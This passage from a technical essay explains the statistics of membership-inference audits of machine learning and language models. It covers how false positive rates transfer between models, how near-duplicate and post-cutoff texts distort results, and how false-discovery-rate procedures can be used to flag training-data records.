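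An auditor with a complete list can easily spot a failure this large. If the TPR is about 0.2%, the test should flag no more than about 0.2% of a pool, even if every record in it is a member. A test that flags 7% of the pool has the wrong threshold, and the auditor should discard the whole list. A rise in the FPR from 0.001% to 0.005% is much harder to notice, but at a base rate of 1% it is enough to make most flags wrong.

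### What zero false flags can prove

The target-based thresholds gave no false flags, and so a PPV of 100% at every base rate. But each target had only about 25,000 non-members. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false flags among n independent non-members is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). With n = 25,000, the true FPR could be as high as about 0.012%.

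For the overfitted models, which had a TPR of 3.956%, an FPR of 0.012% would give a PPV of 77% at a base rate of 1%. The PPV would be 17% for the regularized models and 5% for the transfer-learned ones. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they attribute the perfect scores to thresholds that overfit the target.

The zero was unavoidable. Since 0.001% of 25,000 non-members is a quarter of a record, the threshold has to be at least as high as the highest non-member score. A new non-member from the same source has a one in 25,001 chance of scoring higher than all the others, so the expected FPR on new records is about 0.004%, four times the nominal rate, even on the same model.

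For the same reason, the achieved FPR of 0.002% on the overfitted models doesn't suggest that their thresholds transferred badly. If every model had the same distribution of scores, a median threshold would produce no false flags on half of the targets and an average of about 0.7 false flags per target, which is an FPR of 0.003%. The FPR of 0.033% on the regularized models is far too high to explain this way.

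An auditor therefore needs at least 3,000 known non-members, with none flagged, to show that the FPR is below 0.1%, and at least 300,000 to show that it is below 0.001%.

### Why strict thresholds transfer badly

A strict threshold is in the far tail of the non-members' scores, where a small difference between models changes the FPR by a large factor. Suppose non-member scores follow a bell curve, and the target's curve differs slightly from the shadow models':

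| Nominal FPR | Achieved if the target's scores are half a standard deviation higher | Achieved if they are 20% more spread out |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 0.001% | 0.0083% | 0.019% |

The wider spread multiplies the FPR by 2.6 at the loosest threshold and by 19 at the strictest. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues likewise found that thresholds varied much more between shadow models at an FPR of 0.001% than at 0.1%.

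They explain the effect of generalization by the overlap between LiRA's two curves. In an overfitted model, many members score far above what any model trained without them would give, so the "with" and "without" curves are far apart and small differences between models matter little. Regularization and transfer learning bring the curves closer together. Which curve is higher at an extreme score then depends on small details of each fit and on how confident the target model is, which can vary between models with the same recipe because of random differences in training.

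One result suggests that estimating a separate standard deviation for each record caused much of the trouble. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues used the same standard deviation for all records, the achieved FPR on the regularized CIFAR-10 models fell from 0.033% to 0.002%. The TPR rose from 0.224% to 0.636%, and the pooled PPV at a base rate of 1% would rise from 6% to about 76%. On the overfitted models, however, the attack found fewer members with the shared standard deviation, 2.9% instead of 4.0%.

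A looser threshold transfers better, but it is set to allow more false positives. At a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the achieved rate was 0.101% on the overfitted CIFAR-10 models, 0.189% on the regularized ones and 0.112% on the transfer-learned ones. For the regularized models at a base rate of 1%, loosening the threshold lowered the mean PPV from 66.5% to 21.6% but raised the pooled PPV from 6% to 13%. The strict threshold is therefore better by mean PPV, and the looser one by pooled PPV. An auditor who can recognize and discard a failed audit has more reason to choose the strict one.

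These shadow models had the same design, training recipe and type of data as their targets, but an outsider's usually won't. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports a test of such a mismatch on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. The shadow models had a different design from the targets, a different training method and a larger share of the data. On a network of scientific papers, LiRA's AUC fell by 0.20 to 0.62, and at an FPR of 1% it found only 1.4% of the members. Two other tests that use shadow models did better, with AUCs of about 0.72 and TPRs of 3.8%. The FPR was measured on the target itself, so these TPRs don't include any further error from transferring the threshold.

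### Flags that change from run to run

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also repeated the experiment on regularized CIFAR-10 models twelve times, changing only the random seed. For each run, they trained 256 new models and listed every record that LiRA, at a nominal FPR of 0.001%, correctly flagged on at least one of the 128 models trained with that record.

The Jaccard similarity of the lists is the number of records on all of them divided by the number on at least one. It averaged about 50% for two runs. For all twelve it was 7.6%, or 367 of 4,833 records. Part of this drop is inevitable, since a record has to pass more tests to be on all twelve lists than on two. But the total number of listed records was still growing after twelve runs, so no single run had come close to finding every record the test could detect.

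Adding four runs with different training settings, including one with another model design and one with transfer learning, reduced the similarity further, to 2.5% across all 16 runs. At a looser threshold, with a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the similarity across the twelve runs with the original settings was somewhat higher, at 15.2%.

Every listed record was in the training data of the model on which the test flagged it, so the flags are correct despite the disagreement. But a company can't use one run to find the few records at risk, remove them and assume that the rest are safe. A developer may also have used an article that the test didn't flag.

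The order of the records was more stable than the lists. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues ranked all 50,000 records by the typical gap between a record's scores on models trained with it and on models trained without it. The rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.83. Of the 500 highest-ranked records in one run (the top 1%), about 330 were also in the top 500 of another, and about 90% of the rest were in the other run's top 6%.

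They conclude that LiRA is better for ranking records by risk than for picking out a small, definite set. The ranking needs many models, some trained with each record and some without it, so it shows which records a type of model tends to expose. A publisher can't use it to find out which of its articles a particular commercial model trained on.

### When the target costs too much to imitate

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues took about 29 hours to train 256 small CIFAR-10 models on one graphics card, compared with seven minutes for a single model. An auditor of a large language model needs a method that takes less compute.

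The simplest replacement is to score known non-members on the target itself and set the threshold so that the share of them scoring above it equals the nominal FPR. Ye and colleagues include this among their tests. Because the threshold doesn't have to transfer from one model to another, the achieved FPR should be close to the nominal one if there are enough known non-members and they resemble the non-members in the pool. With 1,000 known non-members and a nominal FPR of 1%, the achieved rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

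The comparison records also have to be real non-members. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* reports results for RMIA, a test that compares each record with a sample of others. At a threshold that only 1% of the sample should exceed, RMIA flagged between 0.11% and 0.20% of the non-members and about 1.9% of the members. The two rates average about 1%, as they would if half of the sample were members. The threshold had fixed the share of all records flagged rather than the false positive rate. Hidden members in a publisher's comparison set would likewise make the threshold stricter than intended, and the test would be more likely to miss members.

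A single threshold for all records makes a test weaker because it ignores how predictable each record is. In experiments by Ye and colleagues on purchase records, a test with a separate threshold for each record found more than ten times as many members at low FPRs, but it used 999 reference models to set those thresholds. An auditor can get some of this benefit with less computation by first adjusting the scores for each record's difficulty. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) reports that this adjustment significantly reduced the FPR of several existing tests without making them less accurate. The ratio to one reference model is one such adjustment, and the auditor can still use known non-members to set its threshold.

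Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, try to recover the separate adjustment for each record without any extra models. LiRA asks how one record scores on many models trained without it. They ask how many similar records score on the one target:

1. Find non-members that resemble the record, or generate altered versions of it with an image model.
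2. Score these neighbors on the target, and fit a bell curve to the scores.
3. Calculate how far the record's own score is into the upper tail of that curve.

The neighbors must be neither too close to the record nor too far from it. If the target trained on a photograph, a nearly identical copy will also get a high score, which raises the curve and hides the photograph's membership. A distant neighbor may be easier or harder than the record, and the curve then gives the wrong FPR for the record. Rita and colleagues found no single distance that works for every record.

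They report that on three sets of photographs the method did much better than an existing test that also uses only one model, and nearly as well as tests that use reference models. But the conditions favored detection. They gave the test photographs wrong labels to make the models memorize them, and for the generated neighbors they reported the best result from 36 combinations of settings. A good TPR at an FPR of 0.1% also doesn't show that the curve is accurate. A record in the top 0.1% of its neighbors' curve has a nominal FPR of 0.1%, but the auditor still needs known non-members to measure the actual FPR.

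A company can improve the method by scoring the neighbors on an early checkpoint of its model, saved before the model began to memorize individual records. Outsiders rarely have such a checkpoint.

### From image classifiers to language models

The rule of three and the difference between mean and pooled PPV apply to any model. Strict thresholds are also sensitive in any model, although how sensitive depends on how the scores are distributed. The specific error rates don't carry over to other models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized classifiers, and they note that large generative models may behave differently.

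Language models are probably more like the regularized and transfer-learned classifiers than the overfitted ones. LiRA separates members from non-members about as poorly on language models as it does on those first two groups. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 on Hayes and colleagues' language models, compared with 0.66 on the regularized CIFAR-10 models, 0.57 on the transfer-learned ones and 0.76 on the overfitted ones. In an audit of a language model, the two curves are therefore likely to overlap heavily, as they did where the CIFAR-10 thresholds failed.

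Audits of language models often use a nominal FPR of 1%, where a mismatch multiplies the FPR by a smaller factor than at 0.001%. But their LR+ is low to begin with, so even a small factor can noticeably reduce the share of flags that are right. The best test in the OLMo 2 experiment had a TPR of 8.8% at an FPR of 1%, so at a base rate of 10%, its flags are right 49% of the time. If the achieved FPR is 2% and the TPR stays the same, they are right 33% of the time.

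A publisher that can get token probabilities from the target model should therefore measure the FPR on that model, not on a smaller imitation. The obvious non-members are the publisher's own articles from after the target's training data ended. The FPR measured on them is right for older articles only if old and new articles would get similar scores had the target trained on neither.

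## Non-members that resemble the training data

A publisher that measures the FPR on its newest articles assumes these articles score like its older non-members. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they measure a test's specificity on healthy volunteers. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein examined tests that doctors had welcomed and later found worthless. They concluded that a study with too narrow a range of patients can make a test look better than it is, both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out.

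### Why the mix of people changes the error rates

In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that tests mostly misclassify people near the dividing line between healthy and ill. Suppose that diabetes means a true fasting glucose level of 7.0 or more, and that measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true level. Someone at 6.8 doesn't have diabetes but tests positive 34% of the time, while someone at 5.0 almost never tests positive. A study whose healthy volunteers are all at 5.0 would find an FPR of practically zero. If one in ten of the healthy people a doctor tests is at 6.8 and the rest are at 5.0, the doctor's FPR is 3.4% with the same test and cutoff.

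Other conditions can also resemble the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of kidney failure, which can raise a blood marker for heart failure.

They illustrate the consequences with an imaginary test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, most of whom presumably have no respiratory symptoms. It finds a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. Another study uses the general population and finds a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 8%. Among 1,000 patients of a family doctor, 100 of them infected, the first study's rates would give 97 true positives and 27 false positives, a PPV of 78%. The second study's rates would give 72 of each, a PPV of 50%.

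Real tests show differences of this size. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* compares studies that recruited patients and controls separately with studies that mostly recruited everyone from one group. For one type of antibody test, the first kind of study had an FPR of 0.7% and an LR+ of about 133, while the second had an FPR of 3.9% and an LR+ of about 21. Separately recruited controls are often "the healthiest of the healthy", according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, but study design may not explain the whole gap because the studies didn't all use the same test kits.

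The FPR also tends to be higher where the disease is more common. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. A likely reason is that places with many ill people also have many who are nearly ill.

The publisher's free and paywalled articles may differ in the same way. The earlier calculation used base rates of 40% and 2.5% for them but the same FPR. Free articles are easier for other sites to copy, so a free article that the developer never collected may still have a copy in the training data, which could cause the test to flag it.

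### When a copy was in the training data

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They distinguished four cases, based on whether a record is in the training data and whether its near-duplicate family (copies and lightly changed versions of it) is. Auditors usually set the threshold using non-members with no family in the training data, then apply it to a pool that contains all four cases.

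The experiment used 200 passages from syndicated news stories, each with near-duplicates in a public collection called CC-News, and 100 passages without any:

1. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, 128 times. Half of the runs included the near-duplicates and half left them out.
2. In every run, they included or left out each original passage at random.
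3. They set LiRA's thresholds for a nominal FPR of 1%, using the runs without near-duplicates.
4. They applied those thresholds to the runs with near-duplicates.

| | No near-duplicate in the training data | Near-duplicates in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original absent | Flagged at about the nominal rate | Flagged 99.7% of the time |
| Original present | Flagged about 62 times as often as if absent | Flagged almost always |

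The LR+ therefore fell from about 62 to 1, so when near-duplicates were in the training data, a flag was no evidence that the original was there too.

LiRA sets a separate threshold for each passage. The plain loss test, which used one threshold for all passages, still flagged 61% of the absent originals at a nominal FPR of 1%. At a nominal 5%, it flagged only 1.2% of absent passages without near-duplicates, so the fine-tuning had not simply raised every score.

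Other tests also failed. At a nominal FPR of 5%, Min-K% flagged 97% of the originals that were not in the training data, and Min-K%++ flagged 82%. A test that compares each passage with paraphrases of itself flagged 58%. Shared wording caused most of the false positives. When Liu and colleagues replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no phrases with the originals, the loss test flagged 10%, twice the nominal rate.

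### Why removing duplicates didn't help

A developer could object that it removes duplicates before training. To test this objection, Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates with a standard method and fine-tuned the model again. The method takes two passages and divides the number of five-token sequences they share by the number that appear in either. It treats the passages as duplicates if the result is at least 0.8.

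Many edited copies fall below that threshold. At a nominal FPR of 5%, the test flagged 92% of absent originals when the closest copy had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8. When the closest copies had been above 0.8 and were therefore removed, the test still flagged about two-thirds of the absent originals because less similar copies remained.

A stricter cutoff would remove more copies, but also articles that merely quote the same speech or press release. Developers remove duplicates mainly to avoid wasting computation and to reduce memorization, so they have no particular reason to remove every version that could confuse an audit.

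### Would a frontier model behave the same way?

These models had learned their training texts unusually well. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them on the test passages, the near-duplicates and only about 6,000 other passages. Without near-duplicates, LiRA could separate members from non-members almost perfectly, which nobody has achieved on ordinary pretraining text. The 99.7% figure therefore shows what can happen, but it isn't a reliable estimate for a commercial model.

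The rates were lower when a different model was fine-tuned with a lighter method. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the loss test flagged 16% of the originals that were absent from the training data but whose copies would survive deduplication. At a nominal rate of 5%, it flagged 37%.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, got almost the opposite result from Pythia models that had only been pretrained. They replaced 5% of the tokens in some members with similar tokens and treated the edited texts as non-members. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, the reference ratio flagged 4.0% of the edited arXiv papers and 8.2% of the edited Wikipedia pages.

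This is weak evidence that real near-duplicates are harmless. The tests had AUCs below 0.6 on every type of text except computer code, so they could hardly detect members, and therefore could hardly detect copies either. Replacing words automatically also tends to raise a text's loss by making it less natural, unlike a news editor's cuts to a wire story.

The risk of a false positive probably grows with the number of copies. In the OLMo 2 experiment, detection of arXiv papers rose from 6% after one copy to 41% after four. If edited copies have a similar effect, a story that ran on many sites could get a high score even if the developer never collected the publisher's own version.

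### The false positive rate of a mixed pool

Let q be the share of non-members that have a near-duplicate in the training data. Let FPR₀ be the rate at which the test flags the other non-members and FPR₁ the rate at which it flags these. Then:

achieved FPR = (1−q)·FPR₀ + q·FPR₁

An auditor who sets the threshold on non-members without near-duplicates in the training data controls only FPR₀, the false positive rate for that group. If FPR₀ is 1%, but a share q = 5% of the non-members tested have near-duplicates and their false positive rate, FPR₁, is 99.7%, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99.7%, or about 5.9%.

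Suppose a test flags 62% of members and 1% of non-members, a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 62. In a pool of 100,000 records with 1,000 members, the auditor expects 620 true flags and 990 false ones, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 39%. Now suppose that 4,950 of the non-members have a near-duplicate in the training data, and that the test flags 4,935 of these and 1% of the other non-members, or about 940. Then 620 of about 6,500 flags are correct, and the PPV falls to 10%.

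| Non-members with a near-duplicate in the training data | Achieved FPR | PPV at a base rate of 1% | PPV at 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0% | 39% | 87% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 24% | 78% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 10% | 54% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 3% | 25% |

A share of 5% is plausible for news. Liu and colleagues found 1,726 families of near-duplicates among 40,000 CC-News passages after removing exact duplicates. Each family has at least two passages, so at least 8.6% of the passages had a near-duplicate within that sample alone. The share would be much lower for private medical records or unpublished manuscripts.

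Raising the threshold may not help much. If q is 5% and the test still flags nearly all non-members with near-duplicates, the achieved FPR can't go below 5%. The LR+ then can't exceed 20, even for a test that finds every member and makes no other mistakes. At a base rate of 1%, that limits the PPV to 17%.

The effect is smaller if near-duplicates only make a non-member look like an ordinary member of a pretraining set. For the arXiv papers in the OLMo 2 experiment, the TPR was 6% at an FPR of 1%, which gives a PPV of 40% at a base rate of 10%. If 5% of the non-members have one copy in the training data, and an edited copy counts as much as an exact one, the achieved FPR rises to 1.25% and the PPV falls to 35%. With four copies each, the FPR is 3.0% and the PPV is 18%.

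### Wrong about the record, right about the text

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the audit is for. In the pool of 100,000 records, only 10% of the 6,496 flags are right if a flag means that the developer trained on the exact record. If a flag means that the developer trained on the record or a near-duplicate, 5,555 of them are right, or 86%.

A benchmark checker usually needs to know only whether a model trained on a test question or something close to it, because a model trained on a lightly edited version has still seen the question. The same may be enough for a newspaper checking for a story it wrote, since an unauthorized copy on another site contains the newspaper's work. But a newspaper that printed a wire agency's story can't use the flag as evidence that the developer took anything from its own site. And if a contract allowed the developer to use one site but not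 another, the dispute is about which site the text came from.

Auditors can sometimes partly determine whether the exact record was in the training data. In the news experiment, the test comparing runs with and without the original had an AUC of 0.75 even when near-duplicates were always present. For image classifiers, the AUC was only 0.52. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learn. A classifier that already labels several copies of a photograph correctly gains little from the original, while a language model can keep improving its prediction of an exact sequence of words.

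To use that remaining evidence, the auditor must train the shadow models on the same near-duplicates that the target trained on. With the whole family included, LiRA had an LR+ of about 28 at a nominal FPR of 1%. An auditor is unlikely to find the whole family, however. Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the target has trained on eight near-duplicates of a passage and the auditor knows only some of them. The nominal FPR was 5%:

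| Near-duplicates included in the shadow models | Achieved FPR | TPR | LR+ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 99% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 19% | 84% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 56% | 8.8 |
| 8 | 5% | 50% | 10 |

Finding half of them was enough here, but an auditor searching the web doesn't know how many there are to find.

### Related text that isn't a copy

Non-members can also get higher scores because the model trained on other texts of the same type. For arXiv papers that neither model had trained on, the log probability under Banaei and colleagues' OLMo 2 model was 0.0421 nats per token higher than under the control run. Including a paper in the training data raised its own log probability by only another 0.0232 nats per token, so almost two-thirds of a member's total gain did not depend on its own membership.

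The effect was much smaller for other types of text. Unseen Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and unseen Stack Exchange posts 0.0066. ArXiv papers made up about 90% of the inserted tokens, which suggests that the FPR can rise with the amount of related training text. But a group of edited Wikipedia pages gained less than ordinary ones, even though the model had trained on more inserted text of that kind.

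If an auditor compares the target model with a reference model that wasn't trained on the related text, the difference will include the target's whole gain from that text, and the auditor may mistake this gain for evidence of membership. For example, if a developer trains on a large archive of business news from a publisher's competitor, the publisher's business articles could score higher than its sports reports even though the developer used neither.

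Theoretical thresholds are also unsafe for this reason. If the standardized ratio for non-members followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 would give an FPR of 1%. But in the OLMo 2 experiment, the non-members' mean was 3.2, and that threshold would have flagged 48% of them.

Adding more documents doesn't remove the error. When Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 unseen arXiv papers with Stack Exchange non-members, the papers looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove the upward shift that every paper in the group shares.

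### A separate threshold for each type of text

When all document types share a single threshold, the arXiv non-members largely determine it, because they have the highest scores. The FPR then differs widely between document types, even when it is 1% overall. An overall FPR of 1% amounts to 48 false flags among the 4,832 non-members. If all 48 were on arXiv documents, the FPR would be 2.2% for those documents and zero for all others.

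Setting the threshold separately for each type raised the plain ratio's TPR from 3.8% to 16.5%, at the same FPR of 1%. The standardized ratio's TPR rose from 8.8% to 31.4%. Most of the benefit went to short documents, as these results for the plain ratio show:

| Type of document | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 1% | PPV at a base rate of 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stack Exchange posts | 0.962 | 52.0% | 85% |
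| Wikipedia pages missing from the earlier training data | 0.900 | 12.7% | 59% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the cutoff | 0.874 | 8.5% | 49% |
| Full arXiv papers | 0.718 | 5.5% | 38% |

These results are much better than the earlier ones, but they used the control run as the reference. With the retrained model as the reference and separate thresholds, the TPR was 8.2% for the plain ratio and 20.2% for the standardized ratio. With the earlier checkpoint, the only one of the three references that an outsider could easily get, both TPRs were below 3%.

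The thresholds also depend on only a few records. For the 600 Wikipedia pages missing from the earlier data, an FPR of 1% allows six non-members above the threshold, so one unusual page can noticeably shift the threshold. Dividing the pool further, for example by topic or author, would make the non-members more comparable but leave fewer of them in each group.

### Articles published after the cutoff

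Articles published after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, so many benchmarks, including WikiMIA, use them as known non-members. But these articles also mention new people, products and events, which the model predicts less well.

Duan and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia, using members from before March 2020. When the non-members were pages from the same period that the dataset's creators had set aside, the loss test had an AUC of 0.52 and the reference ratio 0.58 on the largest model. When the non-members were pages from August 2023 or later, the AUCs rose to 0.68 and 0.80. On average, 13.9% of the newer pages' seven-word sequences appeared in the training data, compared with more than 30% for the set-aside pages.

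A benchmark like this gives the wrong TPR and the wrong FPR. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Members average 0.2, non-members from the same period average 0, and newer articles average −0.5. An auditor who wants an FPR of 1% on the newer articles sets the threshold at 1.83:

| | Measured on newer articles | True for articles from the same period |
|---|---:|---:|
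| AUC | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| FPR at the threshold | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| TPR at the threshold | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| LR+ | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| PPV at a base rate of 10% | 37% | 15% |

The auditor reports a TPR of 5.2% at an FPR of 1%. If the threshold actually gave an FPR of 1% on older non-members, the TPR would be 1.7%.

The error can also go the other way. If a publisher began using AI to draft routine stories, its newest articles might be more predictable than its old ones. The threshold would then be too strict, and the audit would miss members it could have found.

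*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das and colleagues, 2024) showed that members and non-members in published benchmarks can differ so much that simple classifiers reliably tell them apart without querying the model. On several benchmarks, these classifiers did better than the best reported membership tests. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence that a test detects membership. The test might still detect it, because it could respond to both a text's age and its membership, but the benchmark can't show how much each contributes.

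Auditors can also make non-members too easy to identify by discarding any that share much text with the training data, which they may do to make sure the rest really are non-members. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data, Min-K%'s AUC on medical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.79. The remaining papers were easier to recognize as non-members because they were so unlike the training data.

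Banaei and colleagues also removed documents that overlapped with the earlier training data, but they did it before the coin flip. Members and non-members went through the same filter, so it couldn't make one group easier to recognize than the other.

### Can an auditor ever get the right non-members?

Jie Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing in a 2025 position paper that membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data. As Liu and colleagues summarize the objection, an auditor can't sample the right non-member scores for a production model. To measure the FPR for an article directly, an outsider would have to retrain the commercial model without that article. Smaller shadow models and newer articles can only approximate this measurement.

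Liu and colleagues add that retraining wouldn't settle the matter, because the auditor would still have to decide whether to leave out only the article or its near-duplicates too. These choices can give very different FPRs.

The objection is strong against anyone who offers a flag as proof. If a flag only has to justify a request for training records, it may be enough to show that the conclusion would survive a fairly large error in the FPR. By the break-even formula, a flag is more likely right than wrong as long as:

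FPR < TPR × π/(1−π)

With a TPR of 62% and a base rate of 10%, the limit for the FPR is 6.9%. If the FPR is 1% for ordinary non-members and 99.7% for those with near-duplicates in the training data, the mixture formula gives a limit of about 6% for q, the share of non-members with near-duplicates. The auditor and the developer can argue about whether the real share is above or below 6%, which is easier to investigate than the scores of a model that nobody has trained. With a TPR of 8.8%, the best in the OLMo 2 experiment with a single threshold, the limit for the FPR is 0.98%, so even a test that achieves exactly its nominal 1% exceeds it.

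Some non-members come from the same population as the training data. The Pile, the public dataset behind the Pythia models, has a separate test portion, which Duan and colleagues used for their main comparison. The match isn't perfect, because the Pile's creators removed test documents that duplicated training documents. Auditors can also create suitable non-members by choosing at random, before publication, which texts to release and which to withhold.

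Another response is to set the threshold for the worst case, so that the test flags few non-members even if their near-duplicates were in the training data. On the news passages, Liu and colleagues raised a single threshold until the test flagged only 5% of such non-members, but it then missed most members. The TPR fell from 34% to zero for members without near-duplicates and from 99% to 17% for members with them.

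### Checks on the known non-members

The most informative check is to run the same test on a model that can't have trained on either group. For articles from 2025 and 2026, that could be an open model whose training data ended in 2024. If the older articles also score higher on that model, the difference there can't come from membership.

Banaei and colleagues caught a formatting mistake this way. In one part of their experiment, the inserted papers were in LaTeX, a typesetting format, while the papers left out were text extracted from PDF files. The control model had trained on neither group, but it separated them with an AUC of 0.84. After the researchers converted both groups to the same format, its AUC fell to 0.48 for one format and 0.47 for the other, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

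The auditor can also test whether a simple classifier can separate the known non-members from the candidate pool by their text alone, as Das and colleagues did. If it can, the FPR measured on the known non-members may not apply to the pool. This check works best when the base rate is low, because the pool is then almost entirely non-members. In a pool with many members, the classifier might instead be detecting the kinds of text that the developer preferred. If the classifier can't separate the two groups, the FPR is more likely to apply to the pool, but a language model may still respond to differences that a simple classifier misses.

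Duan and colleagues recommend comparing how much wording each group shares with the training data. An outsider without that data could use Common Crawl as a rough substitute. A publisher would also benefit from measuring the FPR separately for articles from one month, six months and a year after the cutoff. If the FPR falls steadily over that time, it is probably higher still for articles from before the cutoff.

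To check for near-duplicates, the publisher can run a separate web search for copies of each flagged article and divide the flags into those with copies and those without. It may also have unpublished drafts of its published articles. A draft that was never shared outside the publisher is certain to be a non-member, and it reads like natural text, unlike an article in which a program has replaced words. If the test flags these drafts about as often as the published versions, it can't distinguish an exact article from a similar one.

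When a search can't rule out near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting only that the model appears to have trained on the record or something very close to it. On the news passages, the loss alone detected the presence of near-duplicates with an AUC of 0.98. This weaker conclusion still requires known non-members of the right type, because an article can score high when the model has trained on many related articles, even if no version of it was in the training data.

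## Screening many records, confirming flags and testing whole collections

In the publisher's first example, a threshold with an FPR of 6.7% flagged 9,130 of 100,000 articles. The publisher needed a base rate to work out how many of those flags were right, but the FPR and the number of flags are enough to estimate an upper limit on the share that were false. Even if no article were a member, the test would wrongly flag only about 6,700 on average, which is about 73% of 9,130. The actual share of false flags was 66%, because 10% of the articles were members and couldn't produce false flags.

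Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg turned this reasoning into a procedure in 1995. The auditor chooses q, the largest acceptable share of flags that are false, instead of an FPR. The procedure then finds the loosest threshold that appears to keep that share at or below q.

### Conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Each candidate first needs a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define one that makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. The auditor scores n known non-members, the calibration set, and counts how many score at least as high as the candidate:

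p = (1 + number of known non-members scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 known non-members score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the candidate is a non-member of the same kind as the others (statisticians call them exchangeable), it is equally likely to have any rank among them, so its chance of a p-value this small is at most 0.5%. Exchangeability fails if the candidate would tend to score higher than the known non-members for some reason other than membership.

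The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then works on all m candidates together:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k·q/m, for every k.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no bigger than that limit.
4. Flag the k records with the smallest p-values.

For example, with 10,000 candidates and a q of 5%, the procedure can flag 200 records if the 200th smallest p-value is at most 0.001. At that threshold, 10,000 non-members would produce about 10 false flags, which is 5% of 200.

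The original guarantee was for independent p-values, but these are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If the known non-members happen to score low, every candidate gets a smaller p-value. The guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence, as Bates and colleagues proved and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains.

### What a false discovery rate of 5% means

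The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false flags among all flags, counting an empty list as zero. Even if a procedure keeps the FDR at or below 5%, someone who receives a list can't assume that 95% of its flags are right. Suppose the developer used none of the publisher's articles. Every flag would then be false, so the procedure would return an empty list at least 95% of the time, and any non-empty list would have a PPV of zero. The PPV therefore still depends on the base rate, even though the auditor never enters one.

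The FDR is also an average over calibration sets, but an auditor usually has only one. Bates and colleagues show that with 100 known non-members, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 10% can plausibly give more than 15%. They propose larger, corrected p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 known non-members, the correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

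In other respects the procedure is stricter than necessary. It counts every candidate as a possible false flag, so the FDR is at most q times the share of non-members in the pool. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* corrects for this by estimating the base rate and multiplying every p-value by one minus the estimate. On WikiMIA, with a 20-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of members found from 52% to 86% at a target FDR of 50%, but only from 0.46% to 1.65% at a target of 10%. The adjustment helps little when members are rare. At a base rate of 1%, it is equivalent to raising the target from 5% to 5.05%.

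On a smaller model, the same method had an FDR of 4.9% at a target of 5%, while another method, which compares each record with synthetic versions of it, had an FDR of 13.1%. However, the target is easy to meet on WikiMIA because the non-members in both the calibration set and the pool are all recent articles. But a publisher has to compare older articles with new ones.

### The shortest list an audit can produce

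A record that scores higher than every known non-member gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n+1). With 3,865 known non-members, the number in the OLMo 2 experiment, this is 1/3,866, or about 0.00026. If an auditor uses a calibration set of this size to screen 10,000 records at a q of 5%, the auditor can flag k records only if k × 0.05/10,000 is at least 1/3,866. The auditor will therefore flag at least 52 records or none at all.

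The audit therefore flags at least 52 records or none, however high any one record scores. It would be enough for 52 records to score above every known non-member, or for 104 to score above all but at most one. The minimum is this high because there are only 3,865 known non-members. Among 10,000 other non-members, about 2.6 would outscore all 3,865 by luck, which is 5% of 52.

In general, the shortest possible list has m/(q(n+1)) records, rounded up. For a q of 5%:

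| Known non-members | Shortest list from 10,000 candidates | Shortest list from 100,000 candidates |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,999 |
| 3,865 | 52 | 518 |
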